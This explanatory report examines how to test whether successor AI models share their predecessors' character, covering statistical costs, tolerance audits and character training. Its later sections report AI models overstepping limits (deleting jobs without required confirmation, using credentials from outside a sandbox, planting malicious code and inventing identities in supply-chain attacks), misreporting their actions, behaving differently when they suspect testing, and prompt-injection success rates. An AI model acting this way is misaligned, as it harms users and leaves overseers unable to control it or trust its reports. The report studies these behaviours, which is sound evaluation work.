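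The two requirements can help the tester choose a tolerance. It should be at least as large as the distance between a model and itself under harmless changes, and smaller than the distance between models that plainly differ. Suppose the old model differs from itself by 0.03 to 0.06 when the tester changes the server and rewords the prompts, and by 0.25 from the most similar model that people agree has a different character. A tolerance of 0.10 would meet both requirements. If the old model differed from itself by 0.30, no tolerance would work, and the tester would need a better measure or a narrower claim.

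A tolerance that holds between successive models may not hold over several generations. If each of five successive models is within a total variation distance of 0.10 of the one before, the last can be as far as 0.50 from the original, because the distances can add up. A developer who wants to preserve a character over several generations should keep comparing new models with the original, or with a fixed set of its answers. The tolerance may also have to vary between actions. Users may not notice if a model is 5 percentage points more likely to open with a joke, but the same increase in its chance of forging a payment could ruin a business.

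The prompt set for a character claim has to go beyond the situations that anyone has tested. A developer could train a successor to match its predecessor on every item in a list, but this would be little evidence that the two match in new situations, which a disposition also covers. According to Loi, the idea of a character explains a recurring pattern only if it leads to predictions about new cases that somebody can check independently. Otherwise it only describes the pattern again.

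This suggests a way to compare two models. Observers read transcripts from the old model and predict what it will do in situations they have not seen. The tester then checks how often the predictions hold for each model. If they hold 85 per cent of the time for the old model and 60 per cent for the new one, some of what the observers learned about the old model's character did not carry over. Keeling and Street's argument that characters are real patterns gives some reason to expect that observers will agree with each other. In the film *Cast Away*, the castaway Chuck talks to a volleyball called Wilson. Two castaways would have no reason to form the same theory of Wilson's personality, because the ball never answers. A language model does answer, so two users who started with the same wrong guess would get the same correction.

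A test of shared character should include whole conversations. In one of Keeling and Street's examples, a user reprimands the assistant for being condescending, and the assistant later apologises profusely when it is condescending again. Opening questions alone would not reveal this behaviour. A claim about dangerous conduct also needs prompts designed to elicit the worst case.

The following table sets out what each of four common claims requires:

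| Claim | Grade | Prompt set |
|---|---|---|
| The new model has the same voice for users | Paraphrase equivalence with a finer sorting rule, which separates answers by manner as well as meaning, within a tolerance | A distribution of real conversations with several turns, including unfamiliar tasks that leave room for manner |
| It has the same values | Decision equivalence within a tolerance, for a published list of actions | A distribution of situations in which values conflict, including kinds that neither training nor earlier tests covered |
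| It has the same safety-relevant conduct | Decision equivalence with a narrow tolerance for each dangerous action, in each situation and not just on average | A list of high-stakes situations, plus a distribution that resembles real use and a search for rare and hostile prompts |
| It is the same entity | None; the claim needs a theory of what persists, such as a conversation's memory | None; the answer depends on facts such as which system continues which conversation |

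## How much harder is each kind of sameness to test?

The difficulty of comparing models depends mainly on how many different outcomes the tester has to tell apart. A decision may have only two, such as deleting a backup or leaving it alone, while the answers to an open question may have hundreds of meanings and vastly more possible wordings. The difficulty also depends on how often the behaviour occurs and on whether the tester wants to show that the models differ or that they are the same.

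### Comparing two rates

Suppose the old model deletes the backup in 25 per cent of its answers and the new one in 20 per cent. If p and q are the two rates, a tester who wants to detect the difference needs about

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

answers from each model. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives a power of 80 per cent. Here N is 7.85 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090 answers per model. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, a gap half as large takes about four times as many answers.

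Rare behaviour takes far more answers to test. Telling a rate of 0.01 per cent from one of 0.02 per cent takes about 235,000 answers per model, and even then the tester expects only about 24 cases from one model and 47 from the other.

### An audit with a tolerance

With enough data, a test of this kind will flag even a trivial gap. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, let the tester set a tolerance, ε, below which a change does not count. Both models answer the same prompts, and a program scores each answer from 0 to 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity. The test then works like a series of bets against the claim that the scores have changed by no more than ε:

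1. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1.
2. A small neural network, trained on the scores so far, gives each possible score a value between −0.5 and 0.5. It tries to give high values to scores typical of the old model and low values to scores typical of the new one.
3. For each prompt, the software multiplies the wealth by 1 plus the value of the old model's score minus the value of the new model's score, and divides by exp(ε).
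4. If the wealth reaches 20, the tester concludes that the behaviour has changed by more than ε.

If the true change is within the tolerance, the wealth has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore check the result after every prompt and stop as soon as it is clear. Doing this with an ordinary test would raise its false-alarm rate.

Suppose answers are either toxic or harmless, and the network gives harmless answers a value of 0.4 and toxic ones −0.4. The wealth is multiplied by 1.8 when only the new model's answer is toxic, and by 0.2 when only the old model's is. Suppose also that the old model's answers are toxic 2 per cent of the time and the new model's 10 per cent, independently. With a tolerance of 0.0038, the wealth grows by about 2.5 per cent per prompt and typically reaches 20 after about 120 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.076, it shrinks, because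 the distance between the two models on the test's scale is only 0.064.

Those two tolerances come from experiments by Richter and colleagues, who measured the distance between Llama 3 8B and the same model with different sampling settings (0.0038), and between Llama 3 8B and a version trained to refuse less (0.076). They then compared the original with five versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. At the stricter tolerance, the test flagged all five in every trial of 4,000 samples, and it flagged fewer as the tolerance rose. The most toxic version had been fine-tuned on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, and it was more toxic than the one trained to refuse less. In a separate translation experiment, they set the tolerance to the change caused by adding examples to the prompt, and the test detected a switch to a better translation model in nearly all trials after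 100 samples.

A pass is much less informative. The test's null hypothesis is that the change is within the tolerance, which it keeps unless the data contradict it. A model can pass because it has hardly changed or because the tester stopped too soon. In another experiment, with a tolerance of zero, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned models to remove their safety training, and the least altered versions still passed in just over 20 per cent of trials. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test is not designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, which make a model misbehave only on a particular trigger.

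### Reversing the hypotheses

A certifying test starts from the opposite assumption, that the gap is at least as large as a stated margin. Drug regulators use this approach, called *equivalence testing*, to compare generic medicines with the originals. The usual procedure requires two one-sided tests to succeed, one ruling out that the new model's rate is higher by the margin or more, and the other ruling out that it is lower by that much. In practice, the tester computes a 90 per cent confidence interval for the gap and certifies sameness if the whole interval lies within the margin.

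If both models delete the backup 25 per cent of the time and the margin is five percentage points, the cost per model is

N = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.05²

or about 1,285 answers. The 1.645 keeps the chance of wrongly certifying a five-point gap at 5 per cent. The 1.28 gives each one-sided test a 90 per cent chance of success, so that both succeed 80 per cent of the time.

Certifying equality within five points thus takes only about a fifth more answers than detecting a five-point gap, but this assumes that the true gap is zero. If the new model's true rate is 23 per cent, the tester has to tell a gap of two points from a gap of five, which takes about 2,500 answers per model. At a true rate of 21 per cent, it takes nearly 22,000. If the true gap exceeds the margin, more data make the models less likely to pass. A narrower margin also requires more answers. With equal rates,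 a margin of one point takes about 32,000 per model.

Both kinds of test can succeed on the same data. Suppose two models give 10,000 answers each and the observed gap is three points. An ordinary test rejects exact sameness, because chance alone rarely produces a gap above 1.2 points. The equivalence test establishes sameness within five points, because it accepts any observed gap below about four. With 1,285 answers per model, neither test would succeed, because a three-point gap would be too small for the ordinary test and too large for the equivalence test.

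### Actions that never occur in the test

If a model takes no dangerous action in N runs, its true rate of dangerous actions is probably below 3/N. A model with rate r has a (1 − r)^N chance of taking none, and that chance falls to 5 per cent when r is about 3/N. After 300 runs without a dangerous action, the rate could still be 1 per cent, and a bound of 0.01 per cent takes about 30,000 such runs.

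The same bound can show that two models have similar rates. If their rates differ by 0.01 percentage points or more, at least one model has a rate of 0.01 per cent or more, and that model has at most a 5 per cent chance of 30,000 clean runs. So if neither model takes the action in 30,000 runs each, their rates probably differ by less than 0.01 points. This test needs an eighth of the data required to tell 0.01 per cent from 0.02 per cent, but it works only if both models' rates are far below 0.01 per cent. A model with a true rate of 0.01 per cent will fail it 95 per cent of the time.

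### When there are very many possible answers

For sampling equivalence, the tester has to compare whole distributions over texts. Let n be the number of possible answers and e the total variation distance that the test must be able to detect. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, give the number of samples that testers need in the worst case, leaving out constant factors:

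- √n/e² to compare a model with a distribution that the tester knows exactly
- the larger of √n/e² and n^(2/3)/e^(4/3) to compare two models whose distributions are both unknown.

The square root comes from counting repeats. Among N samples there are about N²/2 pairs. If a model chooses evenly among a million answers, each pair matches with probability one in a million. If it chooses evenly among only half of them, the probability doubles. With 100 samples, the tester expects no matches in either case. With 5,000, there are 12.5 million pairs, and the tester expects about 12 matches from the first model and 25 from the second. The number of samples needed to see matches is proportional to the square root of the number of possible answers, so the tester can detect the difference without seeing most of the answers.

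When both distributions are unknown, the tester doesn't know which answers should be common. A standard method counts how often each answer came from each model, squares the difference between the two counts and subtracts the sum of the counts. If both models give an answer the same probability, the result is zero on average. An answer that appears 30 times from one model and 10 from the other gives 400 − 40 = 360, while one that appears 22 and 18 times gives 16 − 40 = −24. Canonne and colleagues rescale each result before adding them up, so that a few common answers don't dominate the total.

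### Why tolerance is expensive

These costs are for telling identical distributions from ones at least e apart. A certifying test also has to accept models that are slightly different, and then counting repeats isn't enough. Take a known reference that chooses evenly among a million answers, and two models that differ from it:

- Model A gives one answer an extra probability of 0.0005 and takes it evenly from the others. Its distance from the reference is 0.0005.
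- Model B gives half of the answers 1.5 times their usual probability and the other half 0.5 times. Its distance is 0.25.

Two samples from either model match 25 per cent more often than two samples from the reference. A tester who counts matching pairs therefore cannot tell the models apart, although one is almost identical to the reference and the other is far from it. The tester could distinguish these two by counting answers that appear three times, since A keeps repeating its most common answer. But some pairs of distributions, one close to the reference and one far from it, also agree in how often answers appear three times, four times and so on. Canonne and colleagues use such pairs to prove that no method can avoid needing the extra samples.

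If the tolerance is a fixed share of e, such as half, the test needs about n/log n samples, which is hardly fewer than it would take to estimate the probability of every answer. For smaller tolerances, let e₁ be the distance that the test should accept and e₂ the distance that it should reject. The number of extra samples is about n/log n times the larger of r and r², where r = e₁/e₂². Canonne and colleagues call this the price of tolerance and have determined it up to a factor of log n. A very small tolerance requires no extra samples. For example, with a million answers, a known reference and e₂ = 0.1, the test can accept differences of up to about 0.001 without them.

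The table applies the formulas to two unknown models. The refuting test detects a distance of 0.1, while the certifying test accepts a distance of 0.05 and rejects one of 0.1. Because the formulas leave out constants, the numbers show how the testing effort grows, not the actual amount needed.

| Possible outcomes | Samples to refute | Samples to certify |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,200 | 6,800 |
| 1 million | 215,000 | 2 million |
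| 1 trillion | 2 billion | 900 billion |
| 10^1277 | 10^853 | 10^1275 |

The last row is for 250-token answers drawn from the Llama 3 vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which gives 128,256^250, or about 10^1277, possible answers. Even for a test against a known distribution, √n would be about 10^638.

### Why real tests need far fewer samples

The formulas describe the worst case, in which a model spreads its probability over all n answers. Real models don't do this, because most sequences of 250 tokens are gibberish. Canonne and colleagues also give a formula that depends on the reference distribution itself. To refute sameness, the tester can ignore the least likely answers, up to a total probability of roughly e. The number of samples needed then scales as (Σ q^(2/3))^(3/2) / e², where q is an answer's probability and the sum runs over the remaining answers.

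Suppose a model gives each of four answers a probability of 0.24 and spreads the remaining 0.04 over everything else. For e = 0.1, the formula gives (4 × 0.24^(2/3))^(3/2) / 0.01, or about 190 samples, no matter how many unlikely answers there are. However, the test does not check the answers that share the remaining 0.04. *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (Agarwal, Singh and Thakkar, 2025) uses a similar idea for texts of unlimited length, cutting off the unlikely long texts and testing only the rest.

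This helps most with short or predictable answers. If a 250-token answer carried an average of half a bit of information per token, there would still be about 2^125 (4 × 10^37) typical answers, and the square root of that is about 6 × 10^18.

Practical tests can succeed with few answers because they do not look for every possible difference. In the worst case, two models differ in ways scattered over the answers without any pattern. Quantization or further training instead shifts the same tokens in many answers, so a test that scores similarity can detect the change with ten answers per prompt. Such a test can still miss a difference that its score ignores.

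### Supplying the start of an answer

A tester can also detect differences more easily by supplying part of the answer. Suppose two models differ only in their 200th token, and only after one particular opening. Ordinary sampling may never produce that opening twice, but a tester who can supply the first 199 tokens can sample the next one a thousand times.

Researchers call this *conditional sampling*. In its most powerful form, the tester names any set of answers and gets a sample from within that set. *Optimal mass estimation in the conditional sampling model* (Adar, Fischer and Levi, 2025) shows that the number of samples needed to compare two unknown distributions then grows only with log log n. For n = 10^1277 possible answers, log log n (base 2) is about 12, so the number of samples depends almost entirely on the distance to be detected. But chat services don't let a tester request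 an answer from an arbitrary list of texts.

*Subcube conditioning* lets the tester fix the tokens at any positions and sample the rest. *Random Restrictions of High-Dimensional Distributions and Uniformity Testing with Subcube Conditioning* (Canonne, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies a simple problem, testing whether a distribution over strings of L bits is uniform. Ordinary sampling takes 2^(L/2)/e² samples, while subcube conditioning takes about √L/e². For 100 bits and e = 0.1, that is about 10^17 samples against about 1,000. *Complexity of High-Dimensional Identity Testing with Coordinate Conditional Sampling* (Blanca, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies a weaker form, in which the tester fixes every position except one. For some reference distributions, including those whose positions are independent, the number of samples needed is then roughly proportional to the length. Neither form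 suits an ordinary language model, which writes from left to right and cannot directly sample its third token given its tenth.

*Prefix conditioning* fixes only the beginning, which matches how language models work. Adar, Fischer and Levi (2024), in *Improved Bounds for High-Dimensional Equivalence and Product Testing using Subcube Queries*, use it to compare two unknown distributions over strings:

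1. Draw a complete answer from one model.
2. Choose a position at random and discard everything from there on.
3. Give the remaining text to both models, sample the next symbol from each several times, and compare the results.
4. Repeat with new answers and positions. A few positions get many samples each, in case the difference is small but present everywhere, and many positions get only a few samples each, in case it is large but confined to a few places.

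The argument for the number of samples is similar to the one about adding up KL divergences. By Pinsker's inequality, two models whose answers are a distance e = 0.1 apart must differ by at least 0.02 nats over the whole answer, or an average of 0.00008 nats per token for 250 tokens. The number of samples needed to detect a difference at one position is inversely proportional to a divergence of this kind, so the total is proportional to the length of the answer divided by e², apart from logarithmic factors. (The proof uses a bounded relative of the KL divergence because the KL divergence itself can be infinite.) For larger alphabets, the total is the length times the base-2 logarithm of the alphabet's size, divided by e². A 250-token answer needs about 250 × 17 / 0.01, or 425,000 samples, instead of 10^853.

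Certifying closeness with prefixes takes more samples. *Tolerant Testing of High-Dimensional Samplers with Subcube Conditioning* (Kumar, Meel and Pote, 2023) estimates the probability of a whole answer by multiplying estimates for each position, sampling each position until the symbol in question has appeared a set number of times. The method takes about L³/(e₂ − e₁)^5 samples for strings of L bits. *Tight simulation of a distribution using conditional samples* (Adar, 2026) reduces the number of samples needed to estimate one answer's probability to L²/e². The random errors of L estimates combine to about √L times the error of one, so each estimate has to be accurate to about e/√L, which takes L/e² samples at each of L positions. Adar proves that no method using only prefixes can do better.

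The tester has to repeat this for about 1/e² answers to estimate the distance between the models, so the total number of samples is proportional to L²/e⁴. If each token counts as 17 bits, a 250-token answer has 4,250 bits, and estimating the distance to within 0.1 takes about 180 billion samples. That is far beyond any audit budget, though far fewer than the roughly 10^1275 samples that ordinary sampling would need.

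### Who can supply a prefix?

Anyone who runs a model from published weights can start its answer with any text. Commercial services don't always allow this, and access can change from one model to the next. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an earlier page of its documentation, invited developers to write the beginning of Claude's answer and let the model continue. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from a maker of software for AI agents, reports that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support this. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, trying it on Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error, as it did on Claude Fable 5.

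Outsiders therefore cannot use prefix tests to compare these models with one another. Asking a model in an ordinary message to continue a text is not a substitute, because that changes the prompt and the model may comment on the text instead of continuing it.

### When the tester has both models' probabilities

Most of the cost of certifying comes from estimating probabilities by sampling. A developer who has the weights of both models can compute them instead. The total variation distance is the average, over answers drawn from model B, of

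1 − (A's probability for the answer) / (B's probability for the answer)

with negative values counted as 0. In the example of lending money to a brother, model B says "yes" with probability 0.3, "no" with 0.4 and "it depends" with 0.3, while model A has 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. "Yes" counts 0, "no" counts 1 − 0.3/0.4 = 0.25 and "it depends" counts 1 − 0.2/0.3 = 0.33. The average is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.33 = 0.2, which matches the distance calculated from the table.

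Kumar and colleagues use the same formula with their estimated probabilities. With exact probabilities, every answer contributes a number between 0 and 1, so about 385 answers are enough to estimate the distance to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, however long the answers are. The tester can also take one answer to each of 385 random prompts to estimate the average distance over the distribution the prompts came from.

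The calculation is harder if the models use different vocabularies, because one text can then correspond to several sequences of tokens, and the tester has to add up their probabilities. It is also harder if the models write hidden reasoning before they answer, because the probability of the visible answer is then a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it. In that case, the simple calculation gives the distance for reasoning and answer together, which is at least as large as the distance for the answer alone.

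### The cost of an imperfect judge

For paraphrase equivalence, n is the number of meanings. A question whose answers have 1,000 possible meanings falls in the first row of the table above, and a few thousand answers can be enough even to certify equivalence. But somebody has to sort the answers by meaning, and sorting mistakes affect refuting and certifying in opposite ways.

Suppose a judge model labels each answer according to whether it advises lending the money, and mislabels 10 per cent of the answers that do and 10 per cent of those that don't. True rates of 25 and 20 per cent then appear as 30 and 26 per cent. The gap shrinks from five points to four, and the number of answers needed to detect it rises from about 1,090 to about 1,970 per model.

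The judge's errors make it too easy to certify two models as equivalent. A true gap of six points appears as 4.8, so two models that should fail a five-point margin can pass, and collecting more answers makes this more likely. A tester who knows the judge's error rate can correct for this by reducing the margin to four points, which raises the number of answers needed per model from about 1,285 to about 2,250. If the judge makes more mistakes with one model's style than the other's, the apparent gap can also grow, or appear where there is none.

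### Prompts are a separate cost

The figures so far concern how many answers to collect, but the tester also has to choose prompts. If two models agree on all K prompts drawn at random from a distribution, the 3/N rule applies again, and they probably disagree on fewer than 3/K of the prompts in that distribution. For 3,000 prompts, that limit is 0.1 per cent.

This bound applies only to the distribution that the prompts came from. If one request in 10,000 concerns a dangerous act, a sample of 3,000 requests from ordinary use has a 74 per cent chance of containing none. The tester therefore has to collect dangerous requests separately. If one company's staff write 300 of them, the resulting bound applies only to the kind of request those people write, and attackers may write quite different ones.

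Testing takes many more answers when models respond randomly. Suppose a tester wants to certify that two models delete files at the same rate, within five percentage points, in each of 500 situations. If the models differ by more than that in even one situation, they have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing that test, so the chance of wrongly certifying them is also at most 5 per cent, without any correction for multiple tests. But two identical models with an 80 per cent chance of passing each test would almost never pass all 500. To give them an 80 per cent chance of passing all 500, the tester needs about 4,000 answers per model in each situation, or four million in total.

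Comparing only the average rate over all situations brings the number of samples needed back to about 1,285 per model, one for each randomly drawn situation. This tests a much weaker kind of sameness, because models with the same average can make opposite choices in particular situations.

### Strictness and cost

A stricter grade does not always take more work to test. Sampling equivalence is the strictest grade and the hardest for an outsider to certify, but it often takes the least work to refute, since a few hundred one-word answers can separate two models. Decision equivalence is among the loosest, yet testing it for a rare action can take hundreds of thousands of runs. Greedy equivalence over a list is easy to check but gives little evidence about the other grades.

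Sorting answers by meaning or action never increases the distance between two models' answer distributions. If developers have used both models' probabilities to certify that the distributions of exact answers are within a tolerance, they don't need to test meanings or actions separately on the same prompts. A proven difference in what the models do also proves that they are not sampling equivalent.

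The table gives costs per model. The figures for many outcomes leave out constant factors.

| Grade | Cost of refuting | Cost of certifying | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, over a list | One mismatch, if outputs are repeatable | One run per prompt, if outputs are repeatable | Rounding can make a model differ from itself |
| Sampling, 250-token answers | Up to 10^853 answers in the worst case; often a few hundred for real changes | About 10^1275 answers from text alone; about 385 with both models' probabilities | The number of possible texts |
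| Paraphrase, 1,000 meanings | About 3,200 answers for a distance of 0.1 | About 6,800 answers to accept 0.05 and reject 0.1 | Sorting answers by meaning without bias |
| Decision, common two-way choice | About 1,090 answers per situation to tell 25 from 20 per cent | About 1,285 answers per situation for a five-point margin | The number of situations |
| Decision, rare action | About 235,000 runs to tell 0.01 from 0.02 per cent | About 30,000 runs without a case for a margin of 0.01 points | Hardly any cases to observe |

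## Do successor models behave like the models they replace?

A successor usually has new weights, so a developer who wants it to keep its predecessor's character has to train that character again. AI companies publish few details of how they do this. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues released a public version of the procedure in *Open Character Training* (2025) and applied it to three models from different companies. Their results give some idea of how closely training can match the characters of models with different weights.

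### One character in three models

Maiya and colleagues wrote 11 characters, which they call personas. Most describe a manner, such as the sarcastic, poetic and nonchalant assistants. Three are closer to values: the "flourishing" assistant tells hard truths for the good of humanity, the "loving" one is gentle and cares about all living beings, and the "misaligned" one hides harmful advice behind a helpful tone. The researchers trained each persona into Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Google's Gemma 3 4B in three steps:

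1. They wrote a constitution of about ten statements in the first person. The humorous assistant's constitution, for example, says that it isn't afraid to tease people gently.
2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts in character, with the constitution in its system prompt. The small model answered the same prompts without the constitution. The researchers then trained the small model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own.
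3. The small model wrote 10,000 texts about its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on these.

A model's description of its own personality agrees only weakly with people's impressions of it, so the researchers measured character by the model's choices. They gave the model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing which. The model then answered a real user's request, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait the answer showed. The researchers calculated an Elo score for each trait from 25,000 such judgements. A higher score means that the model picks the trait more often.

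Before training, Qwen leaned towards formal and methodical traits, Llama towards colloquial ones, and Gemma towards enthusiastic and even anxious ones. The average correlation between the models' rankings of the traits was 0.44, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. After training with the loving persona, it rose to 0.87.

That is a large change, but a ranking does not show how strong each preference is. A trait that leads another by 35 Elo points wins 55 per cent of their pairings, and one that leads by 512 points wins 95 per cent. Two models could therefore rank all the traits identically even if one picks "supportive" over "pedantic" 55 per cent of the time and the other does so 95 per cent of the time, a total variation distance of 0.40 on that choice. It would also help to know how well a model's ranking correlates with its own ranking in a second run, since sampling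 noise keeps that correlation below 1.

GLM 4.5 Air wrote the answers that the small models learned to imitate and also judged the results, so it may have been detecting its own version of gentleness in all three. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may introduce bias and circularity, and they recommend human raters. They also note that the small models all had fewer than 10 billion parameters, far fewer than the most widely used models.

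The traits describe ways of interacting, so the experiment is evidence that different models can share a voice, but it is much weaker evidence about the other grades. The loving versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma scored 65, 74 and 59 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They must have answered many factual questions differently, so they would fail a test of paraphrase equivalence on those questions. Some versions also acted alike despite having different voices. When a user asked where to buy steroids, five versions of Llama with different personas all declined, but one was caring, one was sarcastic and one spoke of rivers carving stone. Those five answers are equivalent if actions are classified only as helping or refusing.

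Another of their experiments resembles a developer changing the model in the middle of a conversation. The original model answered a request, the user wrote "Tell me more", and a trained version gave the second answer. A classifier trained to recognise the 11 personas then predicted which one had written the second answer. Its F1 score was between 0.66 and 0.84 for models trained with only the first two steps, because some of them returned to the ordinary assistant's manner of the first answer. With all three steps, the score was between 0.86 and 0.95. A successor's manner thus depends partly on what its predecessor has already written, and a comparison that uses only new conversations will not detect this.

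### How developers compare a model with the last one

When a company releases a model, it often publishes a system card, a report on the tests it ran beforehand. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, compares the model with Opus 4.8, the model it upgrades, and with Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.

An automated audit is the part most directly relevant to character. An investigator model runs the model under test through about 1,600 scenarios, twice each. It can write the system prompt, play the user, simulate tool results, and return to an earlier point to try something else. Mythos 5 then reads each session and scores it on several dozen behaviours, such as helping with fraud, deceiving the user or being condescending. Anthropic plots the average scores, out of a maximum of 10, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

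Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model in the comparison and was less reckless with tools. It refused harmless requests less often than Opus 4.8 but slightly more often than Mythos 5. It ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8 and slightly more often than Mythos 5. In one session, it received a reminder that deleting data needed fresh confirmation from the user. In its reasoning, it treated the user's earlier request to "clean up the batch" as enough, and it deleted 120 jobs.

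Anthropic also found a slightly more condescending tone, as had people who tried the model before its release. The audit therefore covers some of the model's manner as well as its decisions. It does not compare wording or ordinary factual answers, and the company designed the scenarios to bring out surprising or harmful behaviour.

The confidence intervals don't account for the judge's mistakes. Mythos 5 was both the judge and one of the models compared, and the investigators were also Claude models, so they could all overlook the same fault without the intervals showing it. A large change in a few scenarios would also barely affect the averages. A rise from 1 to 10 in 16 of the 1,600 scenarios would add only 0.09. Mythos 5 scores every session on every behaviour, including behaviours that could hardly occur in that session, so Anthropic advises using the scores mainly to compare models.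 The scores cannot easily be converted into a rate of behaviour or a distance between models.

Anthropic reports rates for *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded, with and without private reasoning ("thinking") before the model acts:

| Task | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
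| Coding, with thinking | 7.03% | 0.56% |
| Coding, without thinking | 17.44% | 0.41% |
| Web browsing, with thinking | 31.5% | 3.70% |
| Web browsing, without thinking | 17.8% | 4.30% |
| Web browsing, with the strongest safeguards | 0.08% | 0% |

Opus 5 was much harder to attack than Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8's own results also varied with its settings, as thinking made it 10 percentage points safer in coding and 14 points less safe in browsing. Without thinking, the gap between the two models in browsing was also about 14 points, so a tester who compared the models at different settings could mistake the effect of a setting for the effect of new weights. The last row compares deployed systems with safeguards that block suspicious instructions and actions. One attack in 1,290 succeeded against Opus 4.8 and none against Opus 5, so the two systems behaved almost identically on this test even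 though the underlying models behaved differently.

The safeguards can also make a system behave less like its own model. When they block a request to Opus 5, the older Opus 4.8 may answer instead. Anthropic found that this made the combined system score slightly worse on some measures of alignment, but still considers the combination safer because Opus 4.8 is less capable.

Opus 5.5 came out two months later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes its results on the standard safety tests as broadly comparable to those of Opus 5. In long conversations, the new model handled discussions of biological weapons better, but those about surveillance and influence operations worse. Its single answers were harmless slightly less often, mainly when the topic was illegal drugs. In tests of security work by agents, it helped with legitimate and ambiguous tasks more often than any other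 model tested, and refused malicious ones least often. A general shift towards helping would produce both results.

Its scores on election integrity were slightly lower than those of Opus 5, but within the margin of error. This does not show that the two models are equivalent, but a system card is not meant to show that. A developer deciding on a release mainly wants to know whether the new model is worse. Drug regulators call a test of this one-sided question a *non-inferiority test*. In the earlier example, where two models each delete a backup 25 per cent of the time and the margin is five points, it takes about 930 answers per model, instead of the 1,285 needed to test for equivalence. A model that passes may be much better than its predecessor, and therefore quite different from it.

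Overall ratings are even less informative about whether two models behave alike. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents in the company's cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. The new rating therefore does not measure how Mythos 5.1 differs from Mythos 5, and the safety results comparing the two were mixed.

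### Successors that take different risks

Some comparisons concern a single consequential choice. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. In most scenarios, a model could solve the task only by escaping. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

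| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |

If each model ran once per scenario, chance would shift these rates by little more than two points either way, so the three Mythos models clearly differ. On the same assumption, the average rates of Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are close enough to establish that they are equal within 1.5 points. On this measure, Mythos 5.2 is much closer to Opus 5.5, a model from another product line, than to its own predecessor. The two could still make different choices about whether to escape in up to 6.4 per cent of scenarios.

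Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Recognising tests could explain the whole fall from 21 to 3.1 per cent, but only if the model recognised about 85 per cent of the scenarios, never escaped in those, and behaved like Mythos 5.1 in the rest. The trend across models is not steady, since Anthropic found that Opus 5 voiced such suspicions less often than Opus 4.8 and could not explain why.

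GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to attack software outside the scope of its task. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examined Astra before its release in September 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in a simulated security test, the model sometimes planted malicious code in open-source projects, invented identities to deceive developers, and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It completed such a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

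The number of runs determines whether 6.3 per cent differs reliably from zero, but the gap between Astra and Sol is harder to attribute to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that gap would be about 9 to 37 points with 50 runs per model, and 18 to 27 points with 500. So in these situations, the two models are not decision-equivalent within any tolerance a user would be likely to accept.

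Astra often asked for permission before attacking, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A tester who only counted how often each model consulted the user would have judged Astra the most cautious of the three. When the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

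The institute had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity, so the test compares the models, not the services customers use. The institute's main reservation was that the models may have noticed they were in a simulation, and it concluded only that Astra could possibly attempt such attacks outside one. The result also covers only one kind of situation and doesn't show whether Astra and Sol give similar advice or have a similar manner.

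OpenAI's models looked more stable on a prompt-injection benchmark that Anthropic ran for the Opus 5 card. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.8 per cent of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates for the other two GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, were 30.4 and 43.9 per cent, so the GPT-5.6 models differed more from one another than Sol did from its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

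OpenAI decided against releasing one successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of such differences. It announced the decision in late September 2026, having planned to launch the model in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model also fell short in telling users what it had done. In internal tests, it was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported its actions, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking.

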